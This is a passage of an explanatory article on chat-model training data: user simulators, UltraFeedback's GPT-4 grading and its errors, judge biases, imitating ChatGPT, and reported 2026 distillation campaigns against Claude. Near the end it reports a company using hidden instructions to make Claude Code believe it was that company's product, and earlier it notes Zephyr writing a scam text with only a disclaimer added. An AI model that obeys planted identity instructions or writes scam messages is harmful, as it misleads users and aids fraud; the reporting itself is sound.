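Length is a less reliable sign. Real users in Liu and colleagues' sample wrote 150 words per conversation, or about 21 per turn, while GPT-4o-mini wrote about 60 or more per turn. But *Controllable User Simulation* (2026) reports 113 words per turn for real WildChat users and 68 to 92 for prompted simulators. The choice of conversations probably explains much of the disagreement. Liu and colleagues selected dialogues in which someone works on one task for at least four turns, whereas a broader sample may include more people who paste in long texts.

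Simulated users can also differ from real users in when they push back. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined WildChat conversations in which the assistant challenged or endorsed an opinion the user had stated. Among people who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on OpenAI's gpt-6-luna pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases.

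What mattered much more to the simulator was whether the assistant was right:

| Assistant's position | Real users who pushed back | gpt-6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Challenge, judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| Challenge, judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| Endorsement, judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| Endorsement, judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

In one conversation, a user argued that nothing ever falls into a black hole, and the assistant agreed with part of the argument. The real user then repeated the claim, but the simulator, playing the same user, explained why it was wrong. This looks like a subtler form of role exchange, in which the model speaks as the user but still checks facts like an assistant.

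The result does not hold for every model. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 differed in their responses to challenges and endorsements about as much as real users did, though they pushed back about twice as often as real users or more. Language models also did the labelling in this study, and with one of two alternative judges, the gap between gpt-6-luna and real users nearly disappeared.

### Looking for the user role inside the model

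Jeong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector*, searched for the cause in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text. They gave Qwen 3.5 9B a set of 720 real dialogues and had it reflect on each one twice, once from the user's point of view and once from the assistant's. They then averaged the difference:

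$$v = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{D}|}\sum_{d \in \mathcal{D}} \big(h(d,\text{user}) - h(d,\text{assistant})\big)$$

Here $h$ is the activation at one layer of the model as it begins a reflection on dialogue $d$. Both reflections concern the same dialogue, so the topic largely cancels out, and the vector $v$ mostly captures the difference in role.

Adding a multiple of $v$ to the activations made the model write more like a user. Given the goal of assembling flat-pack furniture, it normally wrote a formal request that mentioned the manual, parts and tools. With the vector added, it wrote two short sentences asking for help. The average rating of how user-like the messages were rose from 1.5 to 3.8 on a five-point scale.

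The user direction also points away from most traits typical of an assistant, such as being cooperative or accommodating. Activation along this direction weakens from turn to turn in simulated conversations, which is consistent with the drift that Ding and colleagues used prompts to counter.

Steering is a crude remedy, though. With it, the simulator predicted that the user would give up early in 67% of dialogues, up from 48%, but it was hardly better at predicting when. Steering also exaggerated user behaviour and could obscure the differences between individual users.

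### Training the simulator on real conversations

A more direct approach is to train the simulator on what users write. *Flipping the Dialogue* (2025) trains UserLM to predict the user's turns in WildChat instead of the assistant's. UserLM was built from Llama 3 models without post-training, so there was no assistant behavior to undo. It came closest to real users overall in the comparison by Liu and colleagues, but it had an advantage because some of the test dialogues also came from WildChat.

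More realistic simulated users also seem to produce better assistants. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026), an assistant trained with a simulator tuned on human data beat every assistant trained with a role-playing model on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real conversations kept out of the WildChat release. The largest gains were in cultural sensitivity, detail and clarity, while numerical accuracy and code did not improve significantly.

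Real users are no guarantee of good training data, however. Du, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *ReSURE*, had automatic graders rate several dialogue datasets. UltraChat came out as high quality, while WildChat and ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's conversations, came out as normal. The team then fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on each:

| Training data | MT-Bench score |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 7.13 |
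| UltraChat | 6.68 |
| WildChat | 7.14 |
| ShareGPT | 6.08 |

Neither the graders' ranking nor whether the users were real or simulated predicted the effect of training. Meta had already given this model extensive post-training, so older ChatGPT answers could easily make it worse. When Du and colleagues gave less weight to dialogues on which the model had an unusually high loss, training on UltraChat raised the score to 7.32. That suggests a minority of the dialogues caused most of the harm.

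### How later datasets compare

Hugging Face compared UltraChat with other datasets while developing SmolLM2, an open model with 1.7 billion parameters, by fine-tuning the pretrained model on each dataset for one pass. Magpie-Ultra contains three-turn conversations that the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 produced with the Magpie method. Magpie-Ultra+ adds examples of rewriting, summarising and following detailed constraints. SmolTalk, the final mixture, also includes mathematics, code and other specialised data.

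| Training data | IFEval | MT-Bench | GSM8K | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 27.3 | 4.66 | 30.4 | 15.8 |
| Magpie-Ultra | 35.5 | 5.22 | 24.3 | 12.0 |
| Magpie-Ultra+ | 48.2 | 5.28 | 19.9 | 12.4 |
| SmolTalk | 46.7 | 5.49 | 43.8 | 18.2 |

UltraChat scored lowest on MT-Bench and on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey precise instructions such as a word limit. But it beat both Magpie sets on GSM8K (school mathematics) and MMLU-Pro (knowledge and reasoning). The datasets differ in their teachers as well as their methods, so the table cannot show how much the simulated user contributed. The targeted data added in Magpie-Ultra+ helped, raising the IFEval score by almost 13 points. SmolTalk does not include UltraChat.

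UltraChat's successor moved in the same direction. For MiniCPM4, a family of small models from 2025, the developers built UltraChat v2 around five skills: applying knowledge, reasoning, following instructions, handling long texts and using tools. Most of it is questions and answers rather than open-ended conversation, and much of it can be checked automatically. For example, programs discard answers that break a stated length limit, and the coding problems come with unit tests. The developers also drop tasks that require the model to write and run code if it hasn't solved them after ten attempts.

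## UltraFeedback: a model grades the answers

Programs can check a word limit or run a unit test, but they can't judge whether advice about vitamins is good. UltraFeedback, a preference dataset from 2023, uses GPT-4 for such judgements, and had it grade four answers to each of 63,967 prompts. In *UltraFeedback*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2024) explain that open-source developers had little preference data because the public datasets were small or limited to particular tasks such as summarising. The largest one they list, from Anthropic, has 118,263 pairs, compared with the 340,025 that UltraFeedback yields.

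### Where the prompts and answers came from

UltraFeedback takes its prompts from six public datasets. It includes 20,000 from ShareGPT, which holds real conversations with ChatGPT, 10,000 from UltraChat, and 10,000 from Evol-Instruct, whose requests a model had rewritten to make them harder. It also includes a sample of the language tasks in FLAN, the training questions from FalseQA, which have false premises, and every question in TruthfulQA. Including TruthfulQA later caused trouble because it is a benchmark for testing models.

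For each prompt, the team picked four models at random from a pool of 17. The pool ranged from Alpaca-7B and Pythia-12B to GPT-4 and included several sizes of some models, such as Llama 2 Chat with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. Including several sizes was meant to separate style from quality. If every answer in a certain style came from a strong model, a reward model could learn to score the style. Scoring by style works less well when weak and strong models write in much the same way.

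Each model also received a randomly chosen principle in its system prompt. One principle was to express doubt with words like "probably", and another was to end with a percentage for its confidence. The resulting answers vary widely, and nearly all are off-policy for whichever model a developer later trains on them.

### How GPT-4 graded them

GPT-4 gave every answer a score from 1 to 5 on each of four aspects:

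- instruction-following: whether the answer does what the request asked, within its restrictions
- truthfulness: whether it fits the facts and the prompt, without contradicting itself
- honesty: whether it expresses as much doubt as it should
- helpfulness: whether it is useful and informative

A lucky guess stated with full confidence should score well on truthfulness and badly on honesty.

Scores from a language model are noisy, and the same answer may get a 3 in one run and a 4 in the next. Cui and colleagues tried to reduce this noise in four ways. They had GPT-4 grade each aspect separately, so that a single number did not have to cover both truth and detail. They defined each score in writing. On instruction-following, for example, an answer that handles one part of the request poorly gets a 2, and one with only minor deviations gets a 4. They put all four answers in the same prompt,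 so that GPT-4 graded them in one run by the same standard. They also required GPT-4 to justify every score using the written definitions.

In a separate step, GPT-4 took the role of a teacher, wrote a critique of each answer, and gave it an overall score from 1 to 10. GPT-4 saw each answer alone and had no written standard for each score.

The team trained a reward model on each kind of score, mixed with other public data. On three datasets of human preferences, the two models' accuracies were within about a point of each other. On the fourth, WebGPT, the model trained on the separate aspects predicted the human choice 65.2% of the time, and the one trained on overall scores 62.0%. Cui and colleagues credit either the separate aspects or the joint scoring, but the experiment can't separate their effects because the overall scores lacked both. Other developers found that some of the overall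 scores were plainly wrong, which may also have contributed to the difference.

GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another. Three students compared 400 pairs of answers, with ties allowed, so random guessing would match 33% of the time. Any two students agreed on 55% to 58% of the pairs, while GPT-4 agreed with each student on an average of 59.7%. GPT-4 did worse on reasoning tasks, where its verdicts differed from the students'. An expert worked out the correct answers to these tasks, and they closely matched the students' verdicts.

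In one published example, GPT-4 seemed to reward longer answers. A user asked for the consensus on the best time to take vitamin D, which needs only a sentence or two. On instruction-following, GPT-4 gave the shortest answer a 3, the next shortest (its own) a 4, and the two longest a 5 each. In explaining the lower scores, it asked for more detail. This is only one case, but a grader can easily make that criticism of any short answer.

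### From scores to pairs

DPO needs one better and one worse answer to each prompt, so developers have to reduce the prompt's sixteen scores to a single comparison. They usually average each answer's four scores and compare the averages, which gives every aspect the same weight and hides how the answers differ.

Suppose one answer scores 5 on instruction-following, 5 on truthfulness, 3 on honesty and 3 on helpfulness. It is correct and does what the user asked, but it is overconfident and not very useful. Another answer scores 3, 3, 5 and 5, so it is helpful and suitably modest but contains errors. Both average 4. The first answer wins with 4.25 if GPT-4 raises its helpfulness to 4, and the second wins if GPT-4 raises its truthfulness to 4 instead. A one-point change on any aspect therefore decides which answer is labeled as better, and that change is well within the random variation of a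 single grading. The student model then learns to prefer everything about the winning answer, including the aspects on which it scored lower.

The size of the lead disappears as well. A pair with averages of 4.25 and 4 looks the same to DPO as a pair with 5 and 1. The reward model that Cui and colleagues trained, UltraRM, keeps this information by subtracting a margin $m$ that grows with the difference between the two grades:

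$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

If the better answer leads by one point, the loss is 0.31 without a margin and 0.47 with a margin of 0.5. Training therefore pushes clearly different answers further apart than near-ties.

Tunstall and colleagues on the Zephyr team at Hugging Face built the best-known pairs. For each prompt, they took the top-scoring answer as the chosen one and picked the rejected one at random from the other three. Always rejecting the lowest-scoring answer would have made the contrasts clearer, but they wanted variety and a harder task. If there are no ties, about a third of these pairs match the best answer with the second best, where a small grading error is most likely to reverse the order.

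*When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that GPT-4 frequently gave the chosen and the rejected answer identical scores. It also reports that an independently trained reward model ranked many pairs in public DPO datasets differently. As further evidence of noise, it cites the 66% to 71% accuracy of UltraFeedback's reward models. This evidence is weaker because Cui and colleagues measured that accuracy on other datasets, which contain other people's preferences.

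*MAPES* (2026) tries to recover some of the information that averaging loses. It assigns each pair to the aspect on which the chosen answer has the largest lead, so that developers can train a separate expert for each aspect. It breaks ties in a fixed order, with helpfulness first. Since the scores are small whole numbers, ties are probably common, and the helpfulness group may contain many pairs in which the chosen answer has an equally large lead on honesty or truthfulness.

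### The value choice inside the labels

A single label per prompt also has to favor one value over another when they conflict. *Helpful or Safe?*, a study from the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested which values UltraFeedback's labels favor by scoring 500 random pairs with other reward models.

| Scorer | Agreement with the labels |
|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-8B (general quality) | 73.0% |
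| ArmoRM-8B (general quality) | 74.6% |
| ArmoRM-8B, safety score only | 45.2% |

The safety score comes from a component of ArmoRM trained on a separate safety dataset. It agrees with the labels slightly less often than the 50% expected from random guessing, and a gap that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. According to the study, this suggests that the labels reflect one particular compromise between helpfulness and safety rather than a universal measure of quality.

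The result fits that reading but doesn't prove it. If the labels systematically preferred unsafe answers, agreement should be far below 50%. The observed 45% is closer to what we would expect if safety had hardly affected the labels. This is plausible because none of the four aspects is safety, and Cui and colleagues say they did not deliberately include safety-related conversations. For most of the 500 prompts, both answers may well have been harmless, in which case their safety scores would differ little.

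A developer who trains on UltraFeedback's labels gets little help with safety. Tunstall and colleagues asked Zephyr for a scam text message, and it wrote one that promised a free iPhone in return for bank details. Preference training had changed the answer mainly by adding a disclaimer that the message was for educational purposes.

### What the preference stage did for Zephyr

Zephyr made UltraFeedback widely known. After supervised fine-tuning on the cleaned UltraChat data, the team trained the model with DPO on UltraFeedback pairs, which involved no human labels. Each run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs. With 7 billion parameters, Zephyr scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had trained on a great deal of human feedback.

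On AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares each answer with one from text-davinci-003, the larger model had a slightly higher win rate than Zephyr, 92.7% against 90.6%. Zephyr was also much worse than the proprietary models at mathematics and code.

To find out which stage mattered, the team trained the same base model, Mistral 7B, in four ways:

| Training | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
| DPO only | 4.76 | 30.8% |
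| SFT on UltraChat | 6.64 | 85.7% |
| The same, then SFT on UltraFeedback's top answers | 6.19 | 78.5% |
| SFT on UltraChat, then DPO | 7.00 | 86.1% |

Most of the ability to chat came from supervised fine-tuning. One pass of DPO after it added 0.36 points on MT-Bench and 0.4 percentage points on AlpacaEval. Tunstall and colleagues describe the gain as large on both tests, but the standard error on AlpacaEval was about 1.2 percentage points.

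The run in the third row trained the model to copy the same top answers used in the DPO run, and the model got worse. So DPO's benefit didn't come simply from exposure to good answers. DPO needs the chosen answer to be better than the rejected one in useful ways, while SFT trains the model to copy everything in the chosen answers, including any faults and the mixed styles of 17 models.

The final MT-Bench score of 7.34 came from three passes of DPO instead of one. After the first pass, the model already ranked nearly all its training pairs correctly, which is normally a sign of overfitting, but its test scores didn't fall. Interconnects' *RLHF progress* questions whether the extra passes changed much, since MT-Bench differences this small are often within the noise.

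A more basic problem is that GPT-4 graded both the training data and the two chat tests. Interconnects suggests this could count as contamination that is hard to measure. Tunstall and colleagues name GPT-4's grading as their study's main limitation, because GPT-4 is known to favour models distilled from it and long answers that may be wrong.

### The wrong tens

Soon after Zephyr's release, staff at Argilla, a data annotation company, sorted the chosen answers in the pairs by overall score and read the ones at the top. According to Argilla, some had the maximum score of 10 next to a highly negative critique. The company found hundreds of such cases, reported the bug to UltraFeedback's developers, and narrowed the search to about 2,000 problematic examples.

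Two thousand answers with a false 10 are less than 1% of the 256,000 answers, but they could spoil up to about 3% of the 64,000 pairs. Each pair uses the highest-scoring of four answers as the preferred one, and an answer with a false 10 almost always scores highest. In the spoiled pairs, DPO trains the model to prefer a very bad answer.

According to Argilla, Zephyr's data was exposed to the error because its pairs were chosen by overall score. Tunstall and colleagues instead describe choosing the answer with the highest mean score, which suggests the average of the four aspects. Argilla's account is probably right, because Argilla had inspected the data and *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* (2025) also reports that the overall score decided the pairs.

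Without waiting for corrected scores, Argilla built new pairs from the average of the four aspect scores, dropped ties, and trained a model called Notus on them using Zephyr's recipe. Argilla's *Introducing Notus* reports that the new method changed the chosen answer for about 30,000 of some 63,000 prompts. It also reports that answers with high overall scores seemed to come from weaker models, as one would expect if many of the overall scores of 10 were wrong.

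The 2,000 errors can explain only a small share of the 30,000 changes. Most must come from ties and ordinary disagreement between GPT-4's two gradings. GPT-4 graded each set of four answers twice, in two different ways, and the top-scoring answer differed nearly half the time.

Even so, the two models performed almost equally well:

| Test | Zephyr | Notus |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.34 | 7.30 |
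| AlpacaEval | 90.6% | 91.4% |
| GSM8K | 12.7 | 15.2 |
| Average of seven academic tests | 52.2 | 52.9 |

Argilla presented Notus as the better model because of its AlpacaEval score, but its lead is smaller than the standard error of about one point. Argilla's *Model Card for Notus 7B v1* leaves open whether corrected overall scores would work better or worse than the averages.

Replacing half of the chosen answers had surprisingly little effect. Perhaps the best two of four answers are often about equally good, so it hardly matters which is chosen. The tests may also be too coarse to detect the difference. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) found something similar when it compared ways of pairing answers. With DPO, random pairs improved the average of four tests by 0.046, compared with 0.036 for pairs chosen by UltraFeedback's method. UltraFeedback's method did better on school mathematics, and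 random pairs did better on following precise instructions. Neither result means that the labels are worthless, since even random pairs need a judge to decide which answer is better.

Researchers continue to use this data. *PLC-DPO* (2026), which presents a method for coping with wrong labels, uses Hugging Face's version of the pairs in its main experiments and leaves the labels unchanged. It also tests the method by swapping the chosen and rejected answers in 5% to 30% of pairs. The baseline without swaps still contains GPT-4's own grading errors.

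### Test questions in the training data

The TruthfulQA questions also created a contamination problem, because many developers report their models' scores on this test. Cui and colleagues searched their prompts for runs of 13 words that also occur in the test sets of AlpacaEval, Evol-Instruct and UltraChat, and removed 48 prompts. They did not check other tests thoroughly, and advised users to do so before training.

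The Zephyr and Notus teams trained on UltraFeedback with the TruthfulQA questions still in it. Researchers at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) then pointed out the overlap, which also affected their own Tülu 2 model. One of Zephyr's most impressive-looking results was its TruthfulQA score of 57.4, the highest among the 7-billion-parameter models in its comparison.

The contamination involves the test's answers as well as its questions. Cui and colleagues chose TruthfulQA partly because its reference answers make it easier for the judge to assess honesty. A model trained on the resulting pairs gets practice in preferring answers that fit those references. Nobody retrained Zephyr without these prompts in the work described here, so the size of the effect is unknown. Argilla warned that its own score was not reliable and promised to remove the questions from later releases.

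### Judges as filters

A judge can also select examples for supervised fine-tuning. AlpaGasus (2023), the best-known case, used ChatGPT to grade the 52,000 examples in Alpaca and kept the roughly 9,000 with the highest grades. The model trained on this smaller set did better than the original Alpaca when GPT-4 compared their answers. Alpaca's examples came from a model and contained many errors, so a filter had a lot to remove.

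Zephyr's ablation is a counterexample, because SFT on the highest-graded answers in UltraFeedback made the model worse. AlpaGasus compared a filtered dataset with the same dataset unfiltered, while Zephyr trained on the extra answers in addition to an already cleaned dataset. Some of those answers may also have been wrongly graded ten. A high grade is evidence that an answer is good, but the answer may still not suit the model or teach it anything new.

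A reward model can also filter answers after training, by picking the best of several. Cui and colleagues had their UltraLM-13B model write up to 16 answers to each AlpacaEval question and let UltraRM choose one. The win rate against text-davinci-003 rose from 76.5% with one answer to 84.6% with two and 91.5% with 16. This shows that UltraRM learned to predict GPT-4's verdicts on new answers. The increase is weaker evidence that the answers were better, because GPT-4 both supplied the grades used to train UltraRM and judged the results.

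### How judges are biased

The errors that matter most in a judge are the consistent ones, since more data doesn't average them out.

The most familiar bias in model grading is a preference for longer answers. Interconnects notes that AlpacaEval added an official warning about this bias, and that when two models have equal win rates, many developers consider the one with shorter answers stronger. In Magpie's filtering of the larger model's data, length accounted for more than half of the apparent gain. Correcting win rates for length is now common, though it can also remove credit for detail that a user wanted.

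Cui and colleagues argue that UltraRM doesn't rely on length, citing a question about Python for which it scored a shorter, correct answer higher than a longer, faulty one. A single example can't settle this, because a reward model could score long answers higher on average and still penalise an obvious mistake.

Position bias can be much larger. SteamSHP, an older reward model that reads two answers together, tended to prefer whichever came first. Cui and colleagues ran it in both orders:

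| Human preference dataset | Accuracy, better answer first | Accuracy, better answer second |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful | 72.0% | 38.8% |
| WebGPT | 72.4% | 52.9% |
| OpenAI summaries | 52.8% | 44.0% |
| Stanford SHP | 71.8% | 31.4% |

On the Stanford data, the order of the answers changed the accuracy by 40 points. Judging each pair in both orders and averaging the results, or at least randomising the order, keeps either answer from gaining an unfair advantage, but it can't turn a poor judge into a good one. SteamSHP's average accuracy on the Anthropic data was 55.4%, not much better than guessing. These figures come from one small reward model, so they are weak evidence of how strongly order affects GPT-4.

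Judges may also favour text from themselves or from related models. One form of this, named "preference leakage" in 2025, occurs when a judge favours a student model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. The student reproduces patterns in the teacher's text, and the judge scores those patterns highly. Zephyr's evaluation has the same weakness, since GPT-4 wrote some of the answers in UltraFeedback, graded all of them, and then judged the finished model.

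The obvious remedy is a judge from another developer. Cui and colleagues tried this with Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, on 266 comparisons between their own models and competitors for which they also had human votes. The figures are the win rates of their models:

| Judge | AlpacaEval | Evol-Instruct | UltraChat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 83.9% | 57.1% | 61.0% | 67.3% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 95.1% | 59.6% | 73.5% | 76.1% |
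| People | 78.5% | 68.1% | 46.3% | 64.3% |

GPT-4's average was only three points from the human average because two larger errors nearly cancelled. It was almost 15 points too generous on UltraChat and 11 points too harsh on Evol-Instruct. Part of the disagreement comes from ties, which people declared more often. The samples are also small, with roughly 90 comparisons per test if they were evenly spread.

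Claude 3 Sonnet's verdicts were further from the human ones than GPT-4's were. Preference leakage is unlikely to explain its generous grades, because none of the 17 models in UltraFeedback's pool was a Claude model. Models from different developers may share some biases, perhaps toward longer answers or polished structure, in which case a second judge would repeat part of the first one's error.

Tests with fixed answers avoid the problem but cover less. Further training UltraLM-13B with reinforcement learning on UltraRM's scores raised its average win rate, as judged by GPT-4, from 52.9% to 69.7%. Its average score on a set of question-answering benchmarks with known answers rose from 63.3 to 64.3. The larger gain may still be real, since preference training mainly changes how a model presents what it knows. But a developer who looked only at the win rate could easily mistake better presentation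 for greater knowledge.

Judges have improved since GPT-4, but the choice of judge still affects results in 2026, as it did in Huang's study of simulated users. When a study compares two datasets, using the same judge for both helps prevent a difference between judges from looking like a difference between the datasets. *Is On-Policy Data always the Best Choice* compares UltraFeedback's answers with new ones from the model being trained, and relabels both sets with the same small judge, PairRM.

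## Imitating ChatGPT and Claude: what a student gets from a stronger model's answers

GPT-4 mainly graded answers in UltraFeedback, but many developers in 2023 wanted a stronger model to write the answers so that their own model could copy them. The best-known early student is Stanford's *Alpaca*. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) took the 175 seed tasks from Self-Instruct, simplified the pipeline, and had OpenAI's text-davinci-003 write 52,000 instructions with answers. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on this data. Generating the data cost less than $500, and training took three hours on eight GPUs and cost less than $100.

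Five of the researchers compared Alpaca's answers with its teacher's on the user-style requests from Self-Instruct, without knowing which model wrote each answer. Alpaca won 90 comparisons and lost 89. With so few comparisons, its true share of wins could be from about 43% to 58%. Even the low end would be impressive for a model this small and cheap.

The team also noticed that Alpaca made things up, seemingly more often than text-davinci-003. For example, it said the capital of Tanzania was Dar es Salaam, which was the capital only until 1974. Alpaca's answers were shorter than ChatGPT's because text-davinci-003 writes short answers.

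Vicuna followed two weeks later. It was a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on ShareGPT, a website for sharing chats. LMSYS, the research group that later launched Chatbot Arena, reported in *Vicuna* (2023) that training cost around $300 and that the model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. GPT-4 judged the quality test, which LMSYS described in a note beside the figure as "fun and non-scientific".

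The number spread more widely than its caveat. The Decoder's *Stanford's Alpaca shows that OpenAI may have a problem* had already reported that the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky saw Alpaca's low price as a threat to companies like OpenAI. By May, many people in the industry believed that closed models would soon have no advantage over open ones.

### Testing the belief

To check this, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues at Berkeley trained a series of ChatGPT imitators for *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023). They separately varied how much imitation data the student got and how capable it was beforehand.

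For broad imitation, they collected ChatGPT answers that were already public, without querying OpenAI. About 50,000 conversations came from ShareGPT, after the team removed duplicates and non-English text. Another 27,000 answers came from a research collection that compares ChatGPT with human writers, and 10,000 came from chatbots on two public Discord servers. The requests were varied. On average, a request's BLEU score (a measure of word overlap) against the most similar other request in the set was 8%, compared with 61% in a sample of similar size from Super-NaturalInstructions.

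The students were the 1.5 billion parameter version of GPT-2 and the 7 and 13 billion parameter versions of LLaMA. Training data ranged from 0.3 million to 150 million tokens, and the loss covered only ChatGPT's side of each conversation.

About 70 crowd workers then compared the imitators with ChatGPT on 255 new prompts, again without knowing which was which. They rated roughly 70% of the imitators' answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's. The researchers write that this quality surprised them. The imitators stayed on task, whereas the untuned models often failed to follow instructions.

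The ratings had one odd feature, though. They rose as the student's size increased, but adding more imitation data soon stopped helping.

The results were much worse on tests with fixed answers. On MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), Natural Questions (short factual questions about topics in Wikipedia) and HumanEval (small programming problems), broad imitation left the students no better than the untuned models, and sometimes worse. More imitation data did not help, but scores rose steadily with the size of the base model.

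### Why the crowd workers and the tests disagreed

The crowd workers were mostly looking at style, which the students had learned very well. Gudibande and colleagues measured this by comparing each student's answer with ChatGPT's answer to the same prompt. The last column compares two ChatGPT answers to the same prompt, so it shows roughly the highest score a perfect imitator could reach.

| Measure | Untuned LLaMA | 20M tokens | 150M tokens | ChatGPT again |
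|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's answer | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, as judged by GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

The student model learned ChatGPT's tone from at most 20 million tokens. Its answers sounded as confident as ChatGPT's, whether or not they were correct.

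One published example concerns two reinforcement learning algorithms, REINFORCE and actor-critic. ChatGPT's answer has an opening paragraph, a list of differences and a summary, and is mostly correct. The student's answer has the same layout but is wrong throughout. For example, it claims that standard REINFORCE uses a separate critic for each action, when it has no critic. A rater who doesn't know the subject can't tell which answer is correct without looking it up, and has little reason to spend the time.

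The choice of prompts also helped the students. The team sensibly left out programming questions because crowd workers couldn't reliably review them, but programming was one of the students' weak points. I suspect some of the disagreement is also genuine.

many everyday requests, such as one for a polite email, need little knowledge, and on those a good imitator may really be about as useful as ChatGPT.

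GPT-4's ratings followed the same trends as the crowd workers', with only a slightly stronger preference for ChatGPT, so using a model as the judge would not have exposed the problem either. Vicuna's 90% figure also came from a model's ratings.

### Learning to guess

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the results to the limits of fine-tuning. A model gets nearly all its knowledge from pretraining, and the imitation data was roughly a thousand times smaller than the pretraining data. Fine-tuning on it mainly trains the model to use knowledge it already has. ChatGPT had far more knowledge than LLaMA, and a few tens of thousands of conversations contain only a small part of the difference.

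This view, which they credit partly to OpenAI's John Schulman, implies that a dataset in which every answer is true can still train a model to make things up, if the answers contain facts the student hasn't already learned. Suppose one such fact is the name of the actor who played the medical examiner in *Hawaii Five-0*, which the teacher gives correctly. The student can lower its loss by memorising the name, which doesn't help with other questions, or by learning to answer any question about an actor with a plausible name, stated confidently. Over thousands of such examples, the second lesson is the one that generalises.

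Text also hides how sure the teacher was. In classical distillation the student sees the teacher's probability $p_T(v)$ for every possible next token $v$, and adjusts its own probabilities $p_S(v)$ to minimise

$$-\sum_v p_T(v)\,\log p_S(v)$$

If the teacher gives Dodoma 60% and Dar es Salaam 40% (treating each name as one token), the loss is lowest when the student does the same. Someone who collects answers through a chat window or an API usually gets the text without these probabilities. If the sampled answer is Dodoma, the loss is $-\log p_S(\text{Dodoma})$, which is lowest when the student gives Dodoma 100%. Sampling many answers to the same question would restore the 60/40 split, but imitation datasets rarely contain more than one or two answers to the same question.

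### Narrow imitation worked

The same team also tried to copy a single skill, answering short factual questions. They took ten examples from Natural Questions and had ChatGPT write 6,000 similar questions with answers of a few words each.

| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad ChatGPT conversations | 10 | 15 |
| 6,000 short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

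ChatGPT scored 31 on this test, so the larger student closed 7 of the 11 points between them.

The student probably didn't learn many of the tested facts from 6,000 examples. Natural Questions counts an answer as correct only if it matches the reference exactly, so a correct name inside a conversational sentence can score zero. This scoring rule probably explains some of the gain, and some of the loss after broad imitation. Gudibande and colleagues attribute the loss to a conflict between conversational training data and the format of the tests. The test also doesn't penalize wrong guesses, so it can't show whether the narrow students had become more inclined to guess.

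"The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs" concluded that open-source developers should build better base models instead of collecting more ChatGPT answers. It described imitation as a good way for a team that already has a strong base model to avoid paying for human-written data. However, the paper tested only supervised fine-tuning, on models that are now very weak. Later student models had better base models and often learned from a teacher's written reasoning as well as its answers, as the models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did.

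### Students that give the teacher's name

A student can also learn to claim its teacher's identity. When a user asks ChatGPT who made it, the answer names OpenAI. Supervised fine-tuning trains the student on that answer like any other, so the student learns to say that OpenAI made it. Futurepedia, a directory of AI tools, lists "accurately identifying itself" among Vicuna's weak points.

Developers can remove such exchanges or write new ones with the right name, but the teacher's name can turn up anywhere in a conversation. A 2026 advisory from three US security agencies reports that the Chinese company MiniMax used hidden instructions to try to convince Anthropic's Claude Code that it was a MiniMax product. This may have been a way to get transcripts that already had the right name in them. But MiniMax also used Claude Code for its own programming, so training data may not have been the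 reason.

If a model calls itself ChatGPT, that is weak evidence that its developer deliberately trained it on ChatGPT's outputs. By 2023, people had posted so many ChatGPT conversations online that the Berkeley team could build a dataset from them for free, and the pretraining data of any model trained on the web since then probably includes some.

### What Chinese developers sought from Claude

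When Alpaca came out, OpenAI's terms forbade using its outputs to build competing models, which is one reason Stanford restricted Alpaca to academic research. For years such terms had little effect. In 2026, American companies published detailed accusations against Chinese companies.

According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for over 16 million exchanges with Claude.

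| Company | Exchanges | What its prompts sought |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading of answers, rewritten political questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | tool use, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | coding agents, tool use |

This looks more like narrow imitation, repeated for one valuable skill after another, than like Vicuna. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, writes that developers can target specific skills by choosing which prompts to send and how many. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

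DeepSeek also had Claude grade answers against written criteria, using it as a reward model, much as UltraFeedback used GPT-4. Anthropic says that other prompts were meant to produce tens of thousands of tasks for reinforcement learning. DeepSeek also asked for harmless-looking alternatives to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer away from censored topics. If so, DeepSeek was using Claude's writing skill to teach its models a behaviour that DeepSeek had chosen, rather than Claude's own.

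In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a completed answer. Reasoning written this way can be useful for training, but it is a plausible account produced afterwards and may differ from how the answer was actually reached.

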